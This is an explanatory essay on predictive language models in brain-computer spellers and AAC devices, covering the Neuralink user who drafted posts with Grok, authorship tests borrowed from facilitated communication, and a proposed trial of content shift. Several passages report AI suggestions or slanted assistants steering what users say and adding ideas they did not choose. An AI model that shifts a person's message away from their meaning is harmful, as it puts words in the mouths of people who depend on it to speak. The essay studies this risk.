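In *MindChat*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested a different type of speller, whose keys flicker at different rates. Looking at a key produces a matching rhythm in the visual part of the brain, which the program can recognise in 1.5 seconds. GPT-4o suggests five words and two whole sentences at a time, based on the conversation and the text typed so far. Ten first-time users copied lines from everyday and medical dialogues.

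The users needed 13.4 keystrokes per line, about 63% fewer than the 35.9 needed in a simulation of the same speller without suggestions. They saved only about 33% of the time, because each keystroke took 7.3 seconds instead of 4.1. Keystrokes took longer because the program had to wait for GPT-4o's answer and then gave users three seconds to consider the suggestions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MindChat doesn't account for the user's style or personality.

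In one of their examples, the program follows "my favorite sport is" with the options soccer, basketball, tennis, baseball and swimming, and both of the sentences it suggests use "soccer". A user who prefers rowing has to start spelling the word.

Better language models may not make these spellers much faster. Parthasarathy, Soetedjo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models*, simulated spelling with EEG recordings from 78 healthy volunteers. Word predictions raised typing speed by up to about 45% when the decoder was trained on the same person's data, and 75% when it was trained on other people's. Several models came within 5% of an imaginary one that always predicts the right word. The main obstacle is now reading the brain signal, and reading it more accurately would also make it easier for users to overrule the language model's predictions.

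### Why copying cannot reveal content shift

| Study | Participants | Task | Keystrokes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 7 healthy volunteers | Copying their own prepared sentence | 53% |
| Hong and colleagues | The same 7 | Improvising any sentence starting with H | 81% |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 first-time BCI users | Copying lines of dialogue | About 63% |
| Lebedev and colleagues | None (simulation) | Correcting misspelled text | None, because users still spell every letter |

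In a copy task, the message is fixed before any suggestion appears. Someone copying "my favorite sport is rowing" will reject "soccer" because it doesn't match the target. If the same person were writing freely and were tired after ten minutes of flashing lights, they might accept "soccer" or write about something else. All seven of Hong and colleagues' volunteers copied their sentences perfectly with suggestions, but they would have done so even if the suggestions strongly influenced free writing.

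Having the volunteers make up their own sentences didn't solve this problem, because they did so before seeing any suggestions. In the improvised task, people could write anything, but there was no intended message to compare the result with. To detect content shift, researchers need people who have something of their own to say and are free to say it differently.

### A Neuralink user who drafted replies with Grok

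Bradford Smith has motor neurone disease and cannot speak. He was the third person to receive a brain implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, and he uses it to move a cursor by imagining hand and jaw movements. In 2025, he invited people on X to ask him anything and said he was typing with his brain. Tangermann reports in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that Smith was also using Grok, an AI chatbot, to generate replies.

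In one reply, Smith said he was "typing this straight from my brain" and compared learning to use the cursor to riding a bike. The reply contained several long dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots. Smith told MIT Technology Review that he had given some text to Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, and asked it to turn the text into full answers. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said.

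Smith used the implant to control the computer, and Grok wrote the reply as it might have for anyone using a mouse. His statement makes him responsible for the reply, as a politician is responsible for a speech that someone else wrote, but readers can't tell from it which details came from him. The comparison with riding a bike may have been in his notes, or Grok may have added it and he may have found it apt. Readers had particular reason to care because they were asking what the experience was like, which only he could know.

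Smith gave another example. A friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith chose a suggested reply that recommended a bouquet of carrots. "What a creative and funny idea," he told the magazine. He didn't think of the joke, but he recognised it as one he wanted to make. AAC users differ on how much authorship matters to them, and Smith seems comfortable sharing it.

Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, described the choice to MIT Technology Review as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Tangermann is also concerned that Musk, who controls the implant company, the chatbot and the platform, might influence Smith's answers. Tangermann offers no evidence that this happened. The concern is reasonable, because the experiments with slanted assistants show that hidden instructions can change what people write, but it applies to any company that supplies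 the model behind a communication aid.

Other implant companies are adding chatbots. Synchron has used OpenAI's models to build a chat feature for its users, according to a news story reposted by Lifeboat. Mark, a 64-year-old user, had spent a year learning to control his laptop and phone with his implant.

Neuralink has since gone beyond drafting text to carrying out tasks on a computer. *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in October 2026, reported on a demonstration by Kenneth, who has had motor neurone disease for seven years. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent carries it out. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube.

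According to the report, agents are appealing because an implant can read only a limited amount of information per second, and an agent can turn one short instruction into dozens of actions without extra electrodes. An instruction to open YouTube is hard to misunderstand. But if Kenneth asked the agent to answer his brother's email, it would have to make up most of the reply, as a communication aid does when it expands a single keyword into a sentence.

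### Control over sending and control over wording

van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, reviewed the ethical literature and distinguish two kinds of control. Executory control is control over whether and when a message goes out, and it protects people from speaking involuntarily. Guidance control is control over what the message says, and it helps the words to match the user's meaning. They name predictive language models as one possible cause of lost control.

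A person can have one kind of control without the other. Smith had executory control because he decided whether to post each reply. He could read and change the text, but Grok generated most of the wording, so his guidance control depended on how carefully he checked the text. By contrast, a speech implant that accurately voiced a private remark would get the wording right but take away the user's choice of whether to speak.

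Engineers have made more progress on executory control. Sankaran and colleagues recommend a separate program that turns on the decoder only when it detects that the user is trying to speak. In one study, such a program detected 98% of attempted words. Sankaran and colleagues also recommend decoding the brain's instructions to the speech muscles rather than more abstract meaning, because private thoughts probably involve those instructions much less. van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that a signal to start speaking can slow or interrupt conversation, and that most mechanisms for guidance control are still only ideas.

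Sankaran and colleagues compare today's use of language models in speech BCIs to autocorrect, which tries to recover what the user has already attempted to say. They warn that autocomplete, which produces words before the user has attempted them, would raise different problems. They want each user to decide how much accuracy to trade for speed, and to be able to change the setting for occasions such as legal testimony. This seems right, but users can only make that choice well if they can tell how often the faster setting produces something they didn't mean.

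### Showing what the model added

Two papers from September 2026 propose ways to make the language model's contribution visible. Khajehnejad and colleagues want BCIs to separate the evidence from the brain, the model's prior, and the rule for deciding whether to output a word, revise it or wait. The screen would show how confident the system is and which words might still change. Users could undo words quickly and limit how much the model completes. When a system paraphrases or predicts what comes next, the researchers would call the result "co-expression" instead of transcription and record where the words came from.

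Labeling a completion or a draft is fairly simple, because the program can identify which words the user selected as a block. Labeling the output of a weighted decoder is harder, because every letter depends on both the signal and the prior. One option would be to mark letters where the prior outweighed the signal. The woman who wanted "tipsy" would see the R underlined, with P beside it as an alternative.

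But if the signal favoured P by 20 to 1 and the priors were right, three out of four such marks would be false alarms, because she would usually have meant R. A user who learns that most marks are false alarms may stop looking at them. The speller could instead mark a letter only when the two possible words would give the sentence very different meanings, but it would need a model to estimate that difference.

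*Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) proposes varying how much the system checks with the user. When the signal is clear and little is at stake, the system completes words immediately. When it is less certain, it shows its confidence or a ranked list of alternatives. When stakes or uncertainty are high, it asks for confirmation or leaves the wording to the user. For example, it could accept a request for water immediately but require a second selection for "I agree to the operation."

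On Hong and colleagues' speller, each confirmation would take another 25 seconds. Confirming a whole sentence once would add little, since writing one took over ten minutes even with suggestions, but confirming every word of a seven-word sentence would add nearly three minutes. Nagarajan accepts that some users will prefer speed and that practical use requires fast assistance.

Nagarajan also warns that a system that learns from which suggestions people accept may treat a tired user's acceptance as approval and offer more of the same. Over time, typing speed would rise while the messages drifted away from what the user wanted to say. Nagarajan calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting" and recommends asking users whether they endorse the finished text as their own.

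Neither paper tests its proposals on users. A label on the user's own screen could help them catch a mistake before sending it, but a label shown to the listener could make the listener doubt sentences the user fully meant, as people in the chat experiments did when they suspected a smart reply.

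## Whether the findings carry over to people who type very slowly

Nearly all the evidence that suggestions change what people say comes from people who can type a sentence in seconds. None of the studies of communication aids and brain-computer spellers compared the content of people's own messages with and without suggestions. The time and effort that typing takes give some idea of how suggestions might affect slow typists, but only a trial could confirm it.

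### What a twelve-word message costs

The figures in this table are hypothetical. Three people each want to send a 12-word message. An assistant offers a sentence that is close to what they mean but not quite right, and choosing it takes 5 seconds.

| Typing speed | Time to type the message | Time saved by accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 40 words a minute | 18 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 15 words a minute | 48 seconds | 43 seconds |
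| 2 words a minute | 6 minutes | 355 seconds |

Suppose three people who type at different speeds would each spend up to 30 extra seconds to avoid the assistant's wording. The fastest types her own message, and the other two accept the suggestion. The slowest would accept it even if she were willing to spend an extra five minutes. This suggests that the more slowly people type, the more readily they will accept a suggestion that poorly matches what they wanted to say.

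The bottom row is realistic. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI-powered communication aids, gives 2 words a minute as an example of how slow these aids can be. *Communication Matters*, a 2018 review of devices for people with motor neurone disease, puts P300 spellers at 2.1 to 5.0 words a minute and some other brain-controlled systems at about one letter a minute. At one letter a minute, the 12-word message would take an hour.

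Many of these users need more than five seconds to choose a phrase, though. The first man who tested SpeakFaster by eye gaze took about 21 seconds when writing his own replies. If choosing takes 20 seconds, the slowest typist in the table still saves 340 seconds.

Correcting the suggestion takes her much longer than it takes the fastest typist. At 2 words a minute, with five characters to a word, she needs 6 seconds for each character. Deleting a wrong five-letter word letter by letter takes her 30 seconds, and retyping it takes another 30. The fastest typist could fix the same word in about 3 seconds. Writing her own message would take her 360 seconds, compared with 80 for a corrected suggestion and 20 for an uncorrected one.

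A slow typist therefore has one reason to accept suggestions and another to leave the mistakes in them uncorrected. The second reason is more worrying, because she can still express exactly what she means if she corrects the suggestions she accepts.

### Reasons to expect a larger effect

Slow typists may also see suggestions for longer. In the essays on social media, a suggestion appeared when the writer paused for about two seconds. With the same assistant, someone who takes six seconds to type each letter would see suggestions for about four of every six seconds, or four minutes of a six-minute message, compared with less than two minutes for the essay writers. In Bhat and colleagues' logs, writers typed about two more words of their own on a topic for each extra suggestion about it, though this is only a correlation. An eye-gaze typist might read fewer of the suggestions, because she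 needs her eyes for the keys.

Aids for people who type very slowly often offer longer suggestions, too. In the 2016 comparison of keyboards, Arnold and colleagues found that people treated single words as predictions of what they were about to write and phrases as suggestions of what they might write. An aid that offers whole sentences is closer to the keyboard that offered phrases.

Fatigue could add to this. Some people make every selection with a single switch, and on one such system, Nomon, they may have to press it several times to select a letter. Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may accept more predictions of whole sentences, and suggest that an aid could offer more of them as the user tires. They haven't tested either idea. Such an aid would save tired users effort, but it would also supply more of their text when they are least able to check it.

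The best data on typing speed and the use of suggestions come from ordinary phones. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) analysed 15,162 people's typing and found that slower typists used suggestions more often, even though the suggestions slowed them down. They must have wanted something other than speed, perhaps less effort or help with spelling. Someone who types so slowly that suggestions can save five minutes has those reasons too, but saving time is a much stronger one. However, a slow phone typist may only be unpractised, and using suggestions more often doesn't necessarily mean saying something different.

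Most of the experiments lacked the pressure of a waiting listener. The people who finished their social media essays fastest also moved furthest towards the assistant's opinion. An AAC user in conversation may be just as hurried, even though they type far more slowly.

### Reasons to expect a smaller or different effect

Many people who refuse a suggestion would type a fragment or say nothing, but the illustration assumes they will type the whole message. In *AI, communication aids and the challenge of authentic authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) report that people who talk through a voice output device mostly say one or two words per turn, often to make up for the delay.

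For slow typists, researchers need to measure how far a message is from what the user meant, as well as from what the user would have typed without suggestions. Suppose a woman who types very slowly wants to tell her sister, "I'm tired, but I've really loved having you all here this weekend." Without suggestions, she types "tired". An assistant could expand this to "I'm tired, but it was lovely to see everyone" or to "I'm tired, so please let me rest". Both differ greatly from "tired", so both count as large content shifts. But the first is much closer to what she meant than "tired" is, and the second might lead her sister to leave early.

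Other people's choices also shape what many AAC users say before any language model is involved. Griffiths and colleagues explain that designers and support staff select many of the words and phrases stored on these devices. Grids of "core vocabulary" are based on how children without disabilities talk, and more personal words come later. Someone who regularly says "I'm fine, thanks" may be choosing it because a therapist stored it and no better phrase is one tap away. A language model could offer more choices, although its suggestions come from other people's writing too.

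Experience may make AAC users harder to influence than the participants in the writing experiments, most of whom used an unfamiliar assistant for a few minutes. Weinberg and colleagues report that Weinberg rarely accepted text from his personalised app, and when he did, he most often took a single word. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 suggestions and accepted two. But he types fast for an AAC user, so he loses little time by rejecting suggestions. Even he sometimes preferred to wait for the assistant. On a subway train with no signal, he delayed answering a question about his research until the next station, where the app reconnected and supplied the explanation.

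AAC users also have more at stake than someone paid to write about social media, because they may use the same device to talk to their family, their doctor and their employer. According to AssistiveWare, they tend to have unusual vocabularies. A general model's suggestions may therefore often be plainly wrong for them and easy to reject, so suggestions that are nearly right are a greater risk.

People who can barely move may also value reliability above speed. *Communication Matters* notes that people with motor neurone disease consider 15 to 19 words a minute satisfactory, but that users of much slower brain-computer interfaces are mostly satisfied with them. The review takes this to support the view that communicating at all, and reliably, matters more to them than speed. That is plausible, but their satisfaction with the only method available doesn't show that they would turn down a faster,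 less exact one.

In face-to-face conversation, the listener can help catch mistakes. Griffiths and colleagues stress that AAC users also communicate with gestures, sounds and looks, and that they and their listeners work out the meaning together. If the device says "please let me rest" and the woman frowns, her sister can ask whether that was what she meant. Her sister couldn't see the frown if she read the same words in an email, and a person almost completely paralysed may be unable to frown.

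Slow typists will probably accept more suggestions and leave more small errors in them. Whether their messages end up further from what they mean is much less certain, because their unassisted messages often leave out so much already.

### Facilitated communication and message-passing tests

In facilitated communication, a helper called the facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm as they type. Proponents believed that the method revealed abilities nobody had suspected. To find out who was writing the messages, researchers used message-passing tests, in which the disabled person has to convey something the facilitator doesn't know.

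In a well-known 1993 version, a T-shaped screen let researchers show the two people different pictures. The pair typed the right name only when both had seen the same picture.

In *Authorship in facilitated communication*, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested all 11 children who used the method in two schools in a Finnish city. The children had used it for one to three years. Based on the typed text, school staff considered six of them to be of normal or even superior intelligence. A speech therapist whom the children knew showed them objects, pictures or written words, and each child typed an answer on a paper keyboard with the facilitator's support. The facilitator sometimes saw the same item, sometimes closed their eyes while the therapist showed it to the child, and sometimes received a different cue.

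Typed answers were correct in 81 of 100 cases when the facilitator knew the answer, and at least partly correct in 3 of 190 cases when the facilitator didn't.

The wrong answers show that the text came from the facilitators. In one task, the child saw a picture of a sleeping rabbit, while the facilitator had only the word "sleeps". The answers included "girl sleeps" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", but none mentioned a rabbit. In a reading task, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 trials in which the child had been given a different word. One boy could write his name with a pen, but typed "gåujy" when his facilitator's eyes were closed. When the therapist turned the keyboard face down, two children turned it back over, and the other children and their facilitators kept tapping the blank paper.

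Supporters of the method argue that formal tests make people anxious. The Finnish researchers therefore used familiar rooms, avoided screens and accepted approximate answers. Anxiety also can't easily explain why the same children named the same objects correctly when the facilitator could see them.

The facilitators probably did not know they were choosing the words. Saloviita and colleagues cite evidence that facilitators move the other person's hand without realising it and are surprised to learn that the words are their own. *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication, found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Schlosser's *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* looked for authorship tests of newer methods that resemble facilitated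 communication and found none that qualified. It recommends that nobody use those methods until such tests have shown that they work.

### What a message-passing test would show about a language model

Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models resemble facilitated communication, with the model or the person who sets it up acting as the facilitator. To illustrate, they typed one side of a chat about rain and a Friday pub crawl into ChatGPT, which wrote the other side fluently without any input from an AAC user. They then gave it a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel Comics, and it produced a new line of small talk in her name each time they typed "next". A relative or carer could write a profile like this and misrepresent the person.

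The comparison is convincing for systems that need no input from the user, especially if the user can't understand the output. It is much weaker for a literate adult who types a few words, reads five sentences and picks one without anyone moving their hand. Griffiths and colleagues accept that not every aid with a language model would raise the same problem.

A message-passing test could distinguish these cases. Suppose an AAC user sees one of eight pictures, and a listener has to identify it from the device's message. The language model has access to the conversation but not the picture. If the user contributes nothing, the listener will be right about 3 times in 24. If the listener is right 20 times, the user is clearly conveying information.

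A listener can pick the right picture even if the model added details the user didn't choose. Someone shown the sleeping rabbit might type "rab sl", and the model might write "The poor rabbit is sleeping after a long day", adding "poor" and "after a long day". The test also works only for factual descriptions. If the device says that the user enjoyed a film, the researcher has no picture to check that opinion against.

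Failure would also be hard to interpret, because the user may have selected the wrong key or the decoder may have replaced an unlikely letter with a likely one. Researchers should therefore also run the test with the language model switched off, to find out how much the user can convey without it.

A more revealing version would use false cues like those in the Finnish study. Researchers could tell the model that the picture shows a sleeping girl while the user looks at a sleeping rabbit. If the final message mentions a girl, the cue given to the model has overridden what the user saw. Researchers could also run the model again without the user's input, which is impossible with a human facilitator. If the model produces the same sentence from the conversation alone, the user's typing made no difference to the wording, although the user may still have chosen the sentence because it was right.

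Any such test should examine the device, not the person. AAC users already face unfair doubts about whether their words are their own, and someone who types independently shouldn't have to pass a test to be believed.

### A feasible trial

To measure content shift, researchers need to follow people writing their own messages. They could recruit 20 literate adults who use their own devices and collect two messages a day from each for 20 days. Even at 2 words a minute, two 12-word messages take only 12 minutes a day.

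The device could first ask the user two or three quick questions about what they want to say, each answered with one selection. It might ask whether the reply is yes or no, how favourable it is from 1 to 5, and which of several topics it will mention. Typing out the gist instead would take as long as typing the message and would turn the task into copying. Answering the questions might make people stick more firmly to their intention, which would hide some of the effect of predictive text. To check for this, the device should skip the questions for a random third of the messages.

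For each message, the device would then turn the language model's suggestions on or off at random. The user's stored phrases would stay available throughout, because they are part of how that person normally talks. Each person would be compared only with themselves, because someone who types by eye gaze and someone who uses a switch may write very differently.

Suppose that users later reject 10% of the messages written without suggestions as "not what I meant", and 20% of those written with them. With 400 messages of each kind, the standard error of the difference is:

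√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 400) = 0.025

The difference of 0.10 is four times as large, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. This calculation assumes the messages are independent. If the assistant affected some people much more than others, the trial would need more participants. An idea from one suggestion could also turn up in a later message written without suggestions, which would make the effect look smaller.

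An ordinary assistant may have no consistent slant, so the trial should include some slanted suggestions. Participants would agree to this beforehand. The suggestions would cover harmless subjects such as films and food, and the messages would go to a researcher so that no friend would be misled. For example, after a user rates a film 2 out of 5, the device would choose at random whether to suggest praise or criticism, and the researchers would check whether the finished review shifted in that direction. Knowing about the slant might make people more careful, but warnings did little to protect the writers in the attitude experiments.

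At the end of each day, the user would mark each message as "what I meant", "close enough" or "not what I meant". Frisch and colleagues propose that users review their own logs and rate the accuracy of AI-assisted messages and how much control they kept. But people who adopt an idea from a suggestion may believe they had it all along. Independent raters who don't know which messages had suggestions should therefore compare each message with the recorded gist.

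Recording messages would change some of them, as Weinberg found. Recording would affect messages with and without suggestions equally, so the comparison would still be fair, but the trial would miss some of people's rudest and most private remarks. A private mode that stores nothing would at least let participants have those conversations on their usual device.

The trial would not work for everyone. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a child who is still learning language may not have a finished thought to express. They describe a therapist who uses a photograph and open questions to help a child tell a story, starting with how the child felt that day, and the child answers, "Nervous." If an assistant turned that answer into a polished paragraph, the child would have less to work out, and there would be no earlier intention to compare the paragraph with. Adults who can't read well enough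 to check a sentence would also need a different trial.

### Design remedies

Bhat and colleagues recommend offering varied alternatives, because a single polished sentence can feel like the default, but they didn't test this. In Buschek and colleagues' email experiment, showing several phrases at once helped people find ideas but made writing less efficient. The loss of efficiency could be greater for AAC users, since Frisch and colleagues note that adding options in Nomon can increase the number of switch presses each selection takes. Variety also helps only if the options differ in ways that matter to the writer. For example, someone who disliked a film can't use five suggestions that all praise it.

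Bhat and colleagues also propose holding back inline suggestions until the writer's direction is clear, and moving suggestions that might change that direction to a sidebar. For slow typists, the delay should depend on how much they have typed, since a two-second pause doesn't indicate whether they have finished thinking. The closest evidence is Röttger and colleagues' study of AI-drafted paragraphs, in which the drafts distorted opinions less when the model had the writer's full paragraph. But someone who has typed a full paragraph no longer needs a draft. At 2 words a minute, each word the program waits for takes the user 30 seconds to type.

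**Expanding the user's own keywords** may still distort what they mean, though it seems a natural compromise. In the same study, drafts based on bullet points distorted opinions almost as much as drafts based on a single number. But those drafts were paragraphs on political questions, and a one-sentence reply leaves less room for additions. Initials restrict the model more tightly than keywords do, but nobody has measured whether using them changes the content less. Telling the model to stay close to the user's meaning may not be enough, since Weinberg's app instructed it not to introduce new ideas and he still found it adding some.

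The case for **easy rollback** rests on arithmetic. At 6 seconds a character, deleting an unwanted 12-word sentence letter by letter takes six minutes, as long as typing one, while pressing an undo key takes 6 seconds. Letting people accept only part of a suggestion also avoids some deletions. Weinberg took only some of the suggested words in about a quarter of the messages where he used suggestions. Frisch and colleagues suggest that an aid could also rely less on its language model when the user makes more corrections, though this too is untested.

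Rollback is easy enough to add to any aid without waiting for a trial. It removes the main reason for leaving a known mistake in a message, but it can't help with mistakes the user hasn't noticed or make the user forget an idea they have already read.
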